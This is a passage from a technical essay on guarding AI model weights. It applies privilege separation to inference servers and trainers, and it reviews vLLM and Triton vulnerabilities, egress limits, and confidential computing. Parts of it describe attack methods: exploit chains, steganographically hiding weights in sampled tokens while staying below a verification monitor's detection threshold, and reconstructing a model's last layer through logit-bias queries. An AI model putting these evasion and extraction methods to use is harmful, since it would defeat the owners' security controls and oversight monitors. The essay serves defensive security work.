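Researchers have found flaws in all four of the places where an attack on a divided program can land:

| Flaw | Location | Would a division have protected the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM's media decoding (CVE-2026-22778) | Untrusted part | Yes, if the decoder had no access to them |
| Triton's shared memory (CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws) | Interface | Only with a simpler interface |
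| ShadowMQ, including CVE-2025-30165 in vLLM | Interface | Only with a safer message format |
| vLLM's prompt cache (CVE-2025-46570) | Trusted part | No, but the flaw exposes prompts instead |
| Nvidia container escapes (CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266) | Shared software | Probably not if both parts used the affected software on one machine |

Five examples are too few to show how common each type is. They also come from researchers who looked for weaknesses, whereas much of the evidence about Chrome comes from real attacks. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in early 2024. In both cases, people who had legitimately received the weights appear to have passed them on, so no division of an inference server would have prevented either leak.

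#### A video that could run commands

To exploit the 2026 vLLM flaw, an attacker first sent an invalid image and got back an error that included a memory address. The flaw is described in *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the American government's vulnerability database. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to make attacks harder, and the leaked address reduced the number of possibilities from four billion to about eight.

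The attacker could then send the address of a malicious video. A JPEG 2000 decoder in a library that vLLM used for video wrote past the end of its memory and let the attacker run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a default installation didn't require a password. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

In vLLM's current layout, the API server loads media, so the faulty decoder was probably already outside the processes that run the model. That separation would have provided little protection, because the API server normally has the same rights as the workers. Chrome decodes even site icons in a sandboxed renderer. With a similar sandbox in vLLM, an attacker who exploited the video flaw could still have read other users' photos and prompts and sent requests to the model, but would have needed another flaw to get the weights.

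A media loader can be dangerous even without a memory error. vLLM can fetch an image from an address that the user supplies, and unless the operator limits which domains it may contact, the user can make it send requests inside the company's network. The vLLM project gives cloud metadata services as an example of a target. These services often supply a machine with its credentials, which might give access to the storage where the weights are kept. A sandbox for the decoder should therefore restrict access to the network as well as to files.

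#### A public feature that opened private memory

The Triton attack also began with an error message that leaked information. Wiz found that a specially prepared large request made the Python component fail and return the full name of its private shared memory region.

Triton also had a public feature that let clients pass data through shared memory. A client named a region, and Triton read input from it or wrote output to it without checking whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name and use ordinary requests to read and change the Python component's private data.

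That data included pointers and a queue of internal messages. Wiz concluded that an attacker could use them to take over the server and steal its models, but withheld the details of this last step. Nvidia released fixes in August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the flaw. About six weeks later, Nvidia disclosed another flaw in access to the same kind of region. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* describes it as a way to corrupt memory, and its official severity score is based on disruption to the server, with no exposure of data.

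An attacker had to take control of OpenSSH's unprivileged child process before exploiting the 2016 shared-memory flaw. Triton's attacker didn't need that step, because the server offered remote clients access to shared memory as a feature. Running the stub process under a separate user account would have helped only if the main server could no longer write to the stub's internal data. OpenSSH's developers removed the shared memory altogether. Doing the same between a language model's text handling and its engine seems practical, since the tokens for a long prompt take up little space.

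#### Messages that contain code

Python programs often use a format called pickle to send objects to each other. A pickle message contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. If a program unpacks a pickle message from an attacker, it may run the attacker's code before it can check the contents.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that several inference servers used pickle with ZeroMQ in this unsafe way. The flaw spread because developers copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the flaw to Meta's software for its Llama models and lists affected projects from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang.

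When an older vLLM engine ran one model across several machines, the secondary machines used pickle to unpack whatever they received from the primary, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*. An attacker who controlled the primary could therefore run code on the others and collect every part of the weights.

vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the flaw at the time. In OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, they explain that the fix would have required extensive changes, that few people were likely to use the affected set-up, and that the old engine was already off by default. They advised anyone still using it to secure the network. The current engine does not have this flaw. This was a defensible decision about old code, but it left the network as the only barrier, and that barrier does nothing once an attacker has captured a machine inside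 it.

Running the receiver under a different account wouldn't have solved the problem, because the attacker's code would have run under that account, with access to the weights. OpenSSH's requests are simple enough that the monitor can reject a bad one without executing any of it. Pickle is an extreme case of the complex objects that Lefeuvre and colleagues found dangerous in interfaces.

Even plain data needs size limits. vLLM can accept embeddings, lists of numbers that represent text or media inside a model, directly from users. Users can compress lists that are mostly zeros, and the vLLM project warns that a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. The server now checks a list's declared size before expanding it. This check prevents crashes, not theft, but a process that holds the model's weights would also need it if it accepted such data.

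#### Faults that a second process would not contain

vLLM can reuse its stored results when two prompts begin with the same words. The second answer then starts sooner. An attacker can send a guess and measure the delay to find out whether another user recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. vLLM cites research in which this worked almost perfectly with only eight tokens.

The engine has to accept these requests because they look like any others, so sandboxing the web server wouldn't help. Operators can stop customers from sharing stored results by giving each one a secret value called a cache salt. The vLLM project doesn't treat this as full isolation and recommends a separate server for each customer who needs it. The leak threatens users' privacy but doesn't reveal the weights.

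The final group concerns containers, which give a set of processes a restricted view of the machine but share its kernel. Wiz also reported two flaws in Nvidia software that allowed escapes from containers. If an operator divides a server into containers on one machine, an attacker who exploits such a flaw might get from the front end to the weights. vLLM's front end doesn't need a GPU, so running it on another machine without Nvidia's software could reduce this risk.

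### Who can start code beside the weights

In training systems, a person may be able to run code beside the weights without exploiting a flaw. Ray treats all the machines in a cluster as equally trusted, and according to vLLM, anyone who can connect to the cluster can run any code on any of its machines. vLLM's Ray workers also receive most of the main process's settings by default, which may include passwords for cloud storage. The important control is therefore the list of people and programs that may submit jobs. For SL3, RAND recommends that no more than 100 people be able to run arbitrary code with limited output, no more than 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 be able to copy the weights. It also recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. Some of its experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people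 with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

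## Dividing an inference server so that request handling cannot read the weights

OpenSSH and Chrome both keep untrusted input away from their most sensitive privileges. An inference server can do the same by putting network handling, media decoding and text processing in an untrusted front end, and keeping the weights in a second process that runs under a different account, preferably on a different machine. vLLM already divides its processes roughly this way, but they normally share the same privileges, and the front end can request far too much. The design that follows is inferred from OpenSSH and Chrome, except where a named source proposes part of it.

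### Which jobs need the weights

| Job | Side | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network connections and their encryption | Front end | Strangers control the input |
| Authentication and billing | Front end | The weight-holding part offers every caller the same service |
| Decoding images, audio and video | Front end, in its own sandbox | Decoders have a long record of memory errors |
| Turning text into tokens and back | Front end | This needs only a vocabulary list |
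| Scheduling: queues and priorities | Front end | These depend on customers, not weights |
| Scheduling: accelerator memory | Weight-holding part | A captured front end could otherwise point one request at another user's data |
| Tool calls | A separate sandbox | They run code and contact other machines |
| Logging | Front end | Logs contain users' text, and a log file is an easy way out for stolen data |
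| Loading weights | Weight-holding part | This needs the weight files and the key that decrypts them |
| Running the model | Weight-holding part | This uses the weights for every token |
| Sampling: choosing the next token | Weight-holding part | Otherwise the scores for all possible tokens would have to cross |

The request-handling part of the server can authenticate customers, whereas OpenSSH leaves authentication to the privileged monitor. The monitor must authenticate users because it grants their rights, so a wrong decision such as SSHole can compromise the whole machine. The part that holds the weights outputs only tokens, so it can work without identifying the customer behind each request. A mistake in the login code would let someone use the model for free or read another customer's conversations, but it would not expose the weights.

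A model that accepts images has weights for processing them, so each image has to reach the part of the server that holds the weights in some form. The front end can decode the image and pass on only an uncompressed grid of colour values, as Chrome does with site icons. If the grid has a fixed size, the part that holds the weights has almost nothing to parse.

Sampling is the only job that should run alongside the weights even though least privilege would put it in the front end. It takes little code and doesn't read the weights, but it needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sending all those scores across the boundary would give a thief a high-bandwidth channel for extracting information about the weights.

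### Four requests and none that returns weights

An interface in the style of OpenSSH's monitor could be this short:

| Request | Contents and size limit | When it is valid | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submit | A request number, a maximum answer length, and token numbers of 4 bytes each, up to the model's input limit | After the weights have loaded, and once per request number | Accepted or refused (1 byte) |
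| Receive | A request number | While that request is active | New token numbers of 4 bytes each, or an end marker |
| Cancel | A request number | While that request is active | Done (1 byte) |
| Report health | Nothing | At most once a second | Four fixed counters (16 bytes) |

The part that holds the weights copies each message before checking it, then rejects any token number outside the vocabulary. Every field has a fixed position and a known size, so the messages don't need pickle or any other format that can contain code. If the model accepts images, the submit request needs another field for the grid of colour values.

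Requests to the process that holds the weights cannot specify a file, a memory region or a method to run, and its replies do not include scores. To change the model, the operator restarts the process with a new signed file. The process reports errors as numbers from a short list, because the attacks on vLLM and Triton both began with an error message that revealed too much. The operator should also turn off crash dumps, since a dump of the process's memory would contain the weights.

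OpenSSH's monitor can simply exit when it receives a forbidden request, because it serves a single connection. The process that holds the weights serves hundreds of users at once, and reloading a terabyte of weights takes time. A better response is to close its connection to the front end and let a supervising program start a new front end.

At start-up, the weight-holding part should open its files, load the weights, and then give up the right to open files or network connections before it accepts any request, much as OpenSSH's child does. Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, the weight-holding part doesn't need root's rights while it works, so the operator can sandbox the trusted part as well as the untrusted one.

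### How much data crosses the boundary

Suppose a server works on 256 sequences at a time and produces 5,000 tokens per second in total. Each step produces one token per sequence, so the server runs about 20 steps per second, and about 1 KB of token IDs crosses the boundary at each step.

Bittau and colleagues' work with Apache suggested that a program slows down if it constantly crosses its privilege boundary. Batching makes this much less of a problem, because one message can carry the new tokens for all 256 sequences. Sending that 1 KB message between two processes takes a tiny fraction of each 50-millisecond step, and vLLM already passes its tokens between processes, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

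The same figures show how quickly a thief could work. Suppose an attacker has taken over the weight-holding part but can send data out only as permitted answers. For a model of 1 TB:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ (5,000 tokens per second × 4 bytes) = 50,000,000 seconds, or about 19 months.

A check that lets through only valid token numbers slows the theft of the weights. A choice among 200,000 tokens carries 17.6 bits, compared with 32 bits for an unrestricted 4-byte number, so the theft would take 2.9 years.

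If the interface also returned a two-byte score for every token in the vocabulary, each generated token would come with 400,000 bytes of scores. The server would send 2 GB per second, and the attacker would have the whole model in about 8 minutes.

| What the interface returns for each token | 1 TB through one server | 1 TB through 1,000 servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 4-byte number | 19 months | 14 hours |
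| A valid token number | 2.9 years | 25 hours |
| A token number and all 200,000 scores | 8 minutes | Half a second |

The last column matters because a large company runs many copies of its model, and an attacker who can capture one server can probably use the same flaw to capture others and leak a different piece of the weights from each. RAND also advises defenders to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they look, which would divide every time in the table by at least ten. The narrow interface gives the defender time to notice a theft from one server, but it can't protect a whole fleet without further limits.

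### Limits on outbound traffic

A compromised weight-holding part can ignore any limit in its own code, and a compromised front end can forward whatever it receives, so something outside both has to enforce the limit. One solution is to put a gate between them that runs on its own machine, holds no weights, and only checks and counts messages from the request table. The gate could be a few hundred lines long, which would make it small enough to audit closely, as OpenSSH's monitor was, even though the weight-holding part is too large for that.

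Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, recommend that no message leave the inference server unless it answers an incoming message, a rule that such a gate could enforce. To send data out, an attacker inside the server then needs an accomplice who submits requests and collects the answers.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that a company might cap the total amount of data its inference servers upload, so that even an attacker who controlled all of them could not get the weights out. Such a cap is simple to enforce, but it works only if the model is large compared with the company's normal output. In the comments, one reader imagines a leak of 128 bytes per user session from a 0.64 TB model. The theft would take about 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, but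 only five months at a billion. According to a reply, it is reasonably likely that a laboratory's total output is comparable in size to the weights of its best model.

Busy services may already have passed that point. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, equal to the output of about 580 of the servers described above. That is the full size of a 1 TB model, so a cap on total uploads would not protect the model for long.

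Companies have started to limit the rate of outbound traffic instead. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes controls that rely on the large size of the weights. Copying them should use an unusual amount of bandwidth and so reveal the attempt, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing weights unnoticed will be very difficult, even for an attacker who has compromised much of its network. It lists these controls among its defences against non-state attackers.

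RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour is far stricter. One server producing 5,000 tokens a second sends out 72 MB per hour in token IDs alone, 180 times that limit. A public service can't operate under a limit meant for researchers, so its operator has to examine what the answers contain as well as how many there are.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker inside the weight-holding part can use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another, to send out stolen data in normal-looking answers. At many points in an answer, several next words are plausible, and the attacker can encode the data in the choice between them. An accomplice who receives the answer can then decode it.

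Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch it by repeating the calculation. A server normally samples a token by combining the model's scores with random numbers generated from a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same token. A separate verification server randomly selects logged answers, repeats the sampling with the recorded seeds, and checks for tokens that don't match.

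Even honest servers don't match perfectly, because computers round off fractions and accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This can change which token wins when two are nearly tied. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, it left about 2% of tokens undetermined. To avoid detection, an attacker has to hide data within that noise.

One estimate for a 30-billion-parameter model is that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of tokens. Theft would then take at least 200 times as long. For example, stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

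The check takes fairly little compute because the verification server already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens in one pass, which typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing the answer did. The server can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The verification server is a second place where the weights could leak, but it needs to send out only verdicts, so its output limit can be extremely low.

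The scheme depends on seeds that the attacker can't choose. A captured server that picked its own seeds could hide data in that choice while every token still matched. The gate could supply a seed with each request. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no other channel. In practice, a captured server could encode data in the length of its answers or the delay between tokens, so they recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding or cutting them to standard lengths.

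*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm based on these comparisons. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the study used the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classified as dangerous. This rule missed every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed and raised false alarms on every matching stream of honest traffic.

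The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It gives little weight to a mismatch between two nearly tied tokens, which honest servers often produce, and more to a mismatch where one token was clearly ahead. It updates a running total after each answer and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Mathematically, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring continues, provided that the traffic still resembles the honest traffic used to set up the method.

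This method caught the attacker without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers on all four models tested. An attacker who knows the seed can change only tokens that were nearly tied, and is much harder to catch. The method detected such an attacker at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but failed to detect a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers on another. At 5,000 tokens a second, a server would produce 250 answers of this length in less than half a minute, so a longer test might have caught more. But the method ignores mismatches that are no more common than in honest traffic, and an attacker can try to stay below that level indefinitely.

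At 0.030 bits per token, one server would need about 1,700 years to leak 1 TB, and 10,000 servers would need about two months. If they could send arbitrary 4-byte numbers, 10,000 servers would need only 83 minutes.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that such slow leaks are still fast enough to steal a small secret. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than two seconds at the same rate. Companies store and back up their weights in encrypted form, and Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key. The operator should therefore keep this key in a process of its own, as OpenSSH does with its host key. That process could decrypt the weights at start-up, pass them to the part of the server that holds them, and erase the key before the first request arrives.

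### What honest answers reveal about the weights

The attacks discussed so far require a break-in, but anyone with an account can collect a model's answers, which reveal something about its weights. In OpenSSH, by contrast, an attacker who controls a child process can collect any number of signatures without learning anything useful about the private key.

The clearest demonstration is by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a large matrix to produce *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. In formula form:

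scores = **W** × **g**

Here **g** is the list of internal numbers, which depends on the prompt, and **W** is the last layer, a table of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns. The vocabulary size, *l*, is much larger than *h*. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192.

Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of **W**. Once an attacker has collected more than *h* lists, the extra ones add no new directions, so the attacker can find *h*, the model's width, with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. The same calculation yields **W**, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

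OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens, which could push any token into that group. Carlini and colleagues used this to reconstruct the scores for all tokens. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

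The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 262 million (0.4%) in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why the attack has not gone deeper. Below the last layer, many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so an attacker can't tell them apart, however many answers they collect. In one small example, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix could change without affecting the output. Khilar tested only toy models and doesn't prove that the limit holds for real ones. The limit would also offer little protection if an attacker could find different weights that worked equally well.

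*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 services rarely returned token probabilities. It also finds that if a service withholds the probabilities but still lists all tokens in order of probability, the order alone reveals an approximate copy of the model's last layer. Listing only a sufficiently small number of top tokens prevents this, and an interface that returns only the chosen token is well within that limit.

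Token rankings can also help the defender. Each model can produce only certain rankings, so the owner of a private model, or anyone else with a few of its rankings, can check whether leaked weights are genuine. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the tested ranking had to include 2,481 tokens to distinguish the model from a close relative. If an inference server returned a ranking that long with every token, a compromised weight-holding part could send out 1 TB in less than six hours. An owner who wants this kind of proof should produce a few rankings in advance and keep them out of the public interface.

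The bias feature is also better left out, so the submit request above has no field for biases. Carlini and colleagues studied interfaces that accept biases but return no probabilities. However, operators often use a similar mechanism to force an answer into a fixed format by ruling out certain tokens, and they would need to add a carefully limited version of it.

This separation does not stop an attacker from copying the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six such attacks and ten defences, using services that return only text. Some of the defences look for suspicious queries, some alter the answers to make them less useful for training, and others help an owner recognise a copied model afterwards. The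 defences worked better against some attacks than others.

Dividing the server can't help against distillation, because distillation uses only requests that the interface should allow. The attacker gets an imitation that is less valuable than the weights, and has to pay for the answers and the training. In the attack comparisons by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model learned from one with 70 billion. An attacker who captures the front end could query the model without paying, though, so the gate should also count requests.

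### Large libraries and shared memory beside the weights

The weight-holding part needs the accelerator vendor's libraries and driver, a machine learning framework such as PyTorch, and often custom code to speed up calculations. The operator can't audit all this code as closely as OpenSSH's 900-line monitor. Chrome's graphics process has the same problem, though the weight-holding part receives only lists of numbers.

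Even if requests contain only lists of numbers, an attacker may find a bug in the code that manages accelerator memory by choosing unusual lengths or cancelling requests at awkward moments. The gate can't detect that these requests are hostile because each one is valid. The operator should send large numbers of random but valid requests to a test server to find such bugs before an attacker does.

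The accelerator's memory also holds the prompts and intermediate results of every user in the batch. A memory error there could put one user's data into another's answer, even if no weights leave the server. Chrome addressed the same problem between web sites by giving each site its own renderers, which use a median of 42 MB each. Giving each customer a separate weight-holding part would require another full copy of the weights, perhaps a terabyte, and lose the efficiency of batching different customers' requests together. This is practical only for customers with very sensitive data or very heavy use. For everyone else, separation between users depends on the code inside the trusted part.

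### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which RAND recommends from SL4 upwards. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel can't read the enclave's memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools inside it. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the code running there, which is called attestation.

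Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic describe how an owner could use this to release weights only to approved code:

1. The owner stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The enclave starts and copies in the encrypted weights.
3. The enclave sends the key service a signed statement of its code, along with a temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the statement, encrypts the weight key with the temporary key, and sends it back.
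5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The enclave can communicate with the outside only through one predefined tunnel to its host machine. That tunnel is a natural place for the request table and the gate.

The accelerator has to be inside the protected boundary too. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode in which data travels to the chip encrypted. An operator can attach other accelerators to the processor's enclave, but the data then crosses the connection unencrypted, which leaves it open to some attacks.

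An enclave protects the weights from the host machine underneath both parts, which privilege separation by itself does not. If an attacker captures the front end and then uses a kernel bug to take over the host, they can read weights held in an ordinary process, but weights in an enclave should still be safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the people the enclave is meant to keep out, including the host's administrators and anyone with access to the storage or the network.

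An enclave gives no protection against a bug in the program inside it. NVIDIA says its technology does not protect against vulnerable inference code, side channels or physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could run code in the enclave by exploiting a mistake in parsing data or a flaw in PyTorch, the Linux kernel inside the enclave, or the accelerator's driver and firmware. Attestation would still report the approved code after such an attack, because it identifies only what the enclave loaded at the start.

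An operator could therefore waste much of the benefit by moving an undivided inference server into one enclave. The image decoder would share the enclave with the weights, so an attacker could still use a malicious video to reach them. The front end has to stay outside. This conflicts with another use of confidential computing, hiding customers' prompts from the company that hosts the service. If only the enclave may decrypt a prompt, the enclave also has to decode the images and split the text into tokens. Two enclaves would solve this, one for the front end and one for the weights, with the request table between them.

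The rules for releasing the key also become part of the trusted code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key service's policy can give themselves the weights. An attacker may also start an old enclave version that has a known flaw, if the key service still accepts it. So whenever the operator fixes a bug in the part that holds the weights, someone has to withdraw the old version's access to the key.

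### Does a division help if the trusted part stays huge?

A sceptic could object that the split does not move the most important code. The libraries, the driver and the custom calculation code still run beside the weights, and they may be much larger than the whole front end. OpenSSH's design worked because its monitor was small, but the part of an inference server that holds the weights will never be.

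Chrome is a better precedent than OpenSSH for an inference server whose privileged part remains large. Chrome's browser process was also large, but moving the parsers out of it removed more risk than their share of the code suggested, because attackers could reach them so easily. The same should apply to a divided inference server. The vLLM video flaw would have been in the front end, and an outsider who can send only token numbers to the process that holds the weights cannot send it a malformed video.

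The size of the weights also helps protect them, an advantage that neither OpenSSH nor Chrome had. An attacker who takes over the trusted part of the server, which holds the weights, must still get a terabyte past the gate as token numbers, in answers that a verification server may check. A backdoor in a library, like the one in xz, would face the same limit. Because the design doesn't rely completely on the trusted part, that part can be large.

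The objection still partly applies to attackers who can wait, who control many servers at once, or who have already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights and need only the key. It is also unclear how many real flaws would fall on each side of the split. A survey of flaws in inference servers and the libraries they load, like the one Barth and colleagues made for browsers, would show how much separating the front end could reduce the risk to the weights.

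## Dividing a trainer when researchers' code defines the computation

A Chrome renderer never needs the user's files, so the browser process can deny it access to them. A trainer is harder to divide because researchers' code works directly on the secret weights. A new layer multiplies its input by them, and a new optimiser overwrites them. Researchers also change this code constantly and often run it before anyone else has read it, while the operator of an inference server can keep the same few programs for months. The attacker may be a researcher, someone using a researcher's stolen account, or someone who wrote a library that the code loads.

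### One training step

Suppose a model with a trillion weights trains on 16 million tokens per step. Each step begins with the data loader, which reads and filters documents, splits them into tokens and assembles a batch. The loader parses untrusted text but doesn't need the weights.

In the forward pass, the accelerators run the batch through the model's layers. Each layer combines its weights with the activations, the numbers output by the previous layer. The last layer produces scores, and the trainer converts them into a probability for every possible next token.

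The loss function compares these predictions with the tokens that came next and returns one number, which is higher when the predictions are worse. Most loss functions need only the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Some need the whole list of scores, and a loss function that penalises large weights has to read the weights.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The accelerators have worked on different parts of the batch, so they add their gradients together. The optimiser then uses the totals to update the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. At four bytes each, these averages take up 8 TB, four times as much as the weights, which are stored at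 two bytes each. The trainer then records metrics such as the loss, and periodically saves a checkpoint.

| Code | Data | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data loader | Reads | No | No | No | Writes |
| Layers, forward pass | Reads | Reads | No | No | No |
| Loss function | Reads | Seldom | Starts them | No | Writes |
| Layers, backward pass | Reads | Reads | Writes | No | No |
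| Optimiser | No | Reads and writes | Reads | Reads and writes | Writes |
| Checkpointing | No | Reads | No | Reads | No |
| Progress charts | No | No | No | No | Reads |

Gradients need as much protection as weights, because anyone who has the starting weights and every gradient can repeat the optimiser's arithmetic and reproduce the finished model. If the starting weights were random, a thief may be able to regenerate them from a seed in a settings file.

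### Where a cut is affordable

Splitting OpenSSH barely slowed it because little data passed between the parts. A trainer is also better split where little data has to cross, and the amount depends heavily on where the split is. A trillion two-byte gradients come to 2 TB per step, while 16 million four-byte token IDs come to 64 MB, about 31,000 times less. The table below assumes a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, a model with 16,384 activations per token in each layer, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

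| Position of the cut | What crosses | Amount in one direction | Time on one link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between the data loader and the model | A token number for each token | 64 MB | 1.3 ms |
| Around an ordinary loss function | A four-byte log probability out and a four-byte gradient back for each token | 64 MB | 1.3 ms |
| Around one layer | Two-byte activations | 524 GB | 10 s |
| Around the optimiser | Gradients out and new weights back | 2 TB | 40 s |
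| Around a loss function that needs every score | Two-byte scores | 6.4 TB | 128 s |

A large trainer can use many links in parallel. With 1,000 links, gradients would reach a separate optimiser in 40 milliseconds, so bandwidth alone doesn't rule out separating it. But an optimiser on the untrusted side would receive every gradient and return every new weight, so the boundary would protect nothing. The useful places to divide the trainer are those where little data crosses the boundary. Data loading and most loss functions can move to the untrusted side, while the layers, the backward pass and the optimiser have to stay with the weights.

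Even small messages could slow a trainer if the accelerators had to wait for them. Google's Pathways, which Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues described in 2022, suggests that a separate controller need not be slow. In Pathways, one program directs the work of all the accelerators and refers to data in their memory through handles, so the data can stay where it is. It kept 2,048 of Google's accelerators almost fully busy, matching a system in which every machine ran its own copy of the program. At that scale, each piece of work had to last at least about 35 milliseconds to hide the delay from central control, and a training step for a large model usually takes seconds. Pathways wasn't a security boundary, because the user's program chose which functions to run and could fetch the results.

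### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | What researchers lose | What an attacker with a researcher's account keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed set of remote training calls | New layers and optimisers, and a direct view of the model's internals | Use of the model, its token probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune it |
| A description of the computation, which a trusted part checks and runs | Some freedom in how they program, and hand-written accelerator code | Whatever the permitted outputs can carry |
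| Review and signing of all code beside the weights | Quick changes | Anything the reviewers miss |
| Free experiments on less valuable models only | Free access to the best model | The lesser models, and the research ideas in their code |

### Remote calls: the example of Tinker

Thinking Machines launched a training service called Tinker on 1 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). The user writes a training loop in Python and runs it on an ordinary computer without accelerators. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the user controls the data, the loss function and the loop, while the company's servers do the distributed computation and recover from hardware failures.

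Four calls do most of the work:

| Call | What the user sends | What the server returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `forward_backward` | Tokens, the name of a loss function, and a few numbers for each token | The log probability of each target token, and the total loss |
| `optim_step` | Settings such as the learning rate | Confirmation that it has updated the model |
| `sample` | A prompt and a length limit | Generated tokens |
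| `save_state` | A name | The checkpoint's location |

These calls cover a surprising amount of research. In reinforcement learning, for example, the user's own program can set the tasks and judge the model's answers. It then sends a number called an advantage for each token, positive to make the token more likely and negative to make it less likely. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* gives the simplest built-in version of the calculation:

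loss = −Σ (*p* / *q*) × *A*

Here *A* is the advantage, *p* is the probability that the model now gives the token, and *q* is the probability it gave the token when it generated the answer. The server needs the weights to calculate *p*, but the user can calculate *A* by any method, without access to the weights.

A researcher can also write a new loss function, as Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains:

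1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log probabilities, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on.
2. The researcher's computer calculates the loss from them, then calculates how much it would change with each log probability. These are the numbers *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on.
3. The server receives the *g* values and runs a forward and backward pass with a stand-in loss, *g*₁ℓ₁ + *g*₂ℓ₂ + …, in which it treats the *g* values as constants.

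By the chain rule, the stand-in has the same gradient for every weight as the researcher's loss. The researcher's function never reaches the server, so an attacker cannot use it to run code there, whereas attackers could run code on older inference servers through pickle messages. The method requires an extra forward pass, and Thinking Machines says it uses 1.5 times the computation and takes up to three times as long.

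In its *TrainingClient* documentation, Thinking Machines describes the result of `forward_backward` as including gradients, but the outputs it lists for each loss function don't include them. The difference matters to anyone copying the design, because if the server returned full gradients, it would reveal most of what the boundary should protect.

Tinker trains only a small addition to each model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a large matrix **W** unchanged and learns a correction **B** × **A**, so the layer calculates with **W** + **B** × **A**. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix **W** contains 67 million weights. At a rank of 32, **B** has 32 columns and **A** has 32 rows, so together they contain 524,288 weights, 1/128 as many. The interface doesn't depend on LoRA. Together AI's *API Reference* lists very similar calls for LoRA and full-weight training, and Fireworks AI uses the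 same exchange for custom loss functions. The interface also works with very large models. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Which weights leave Tinker

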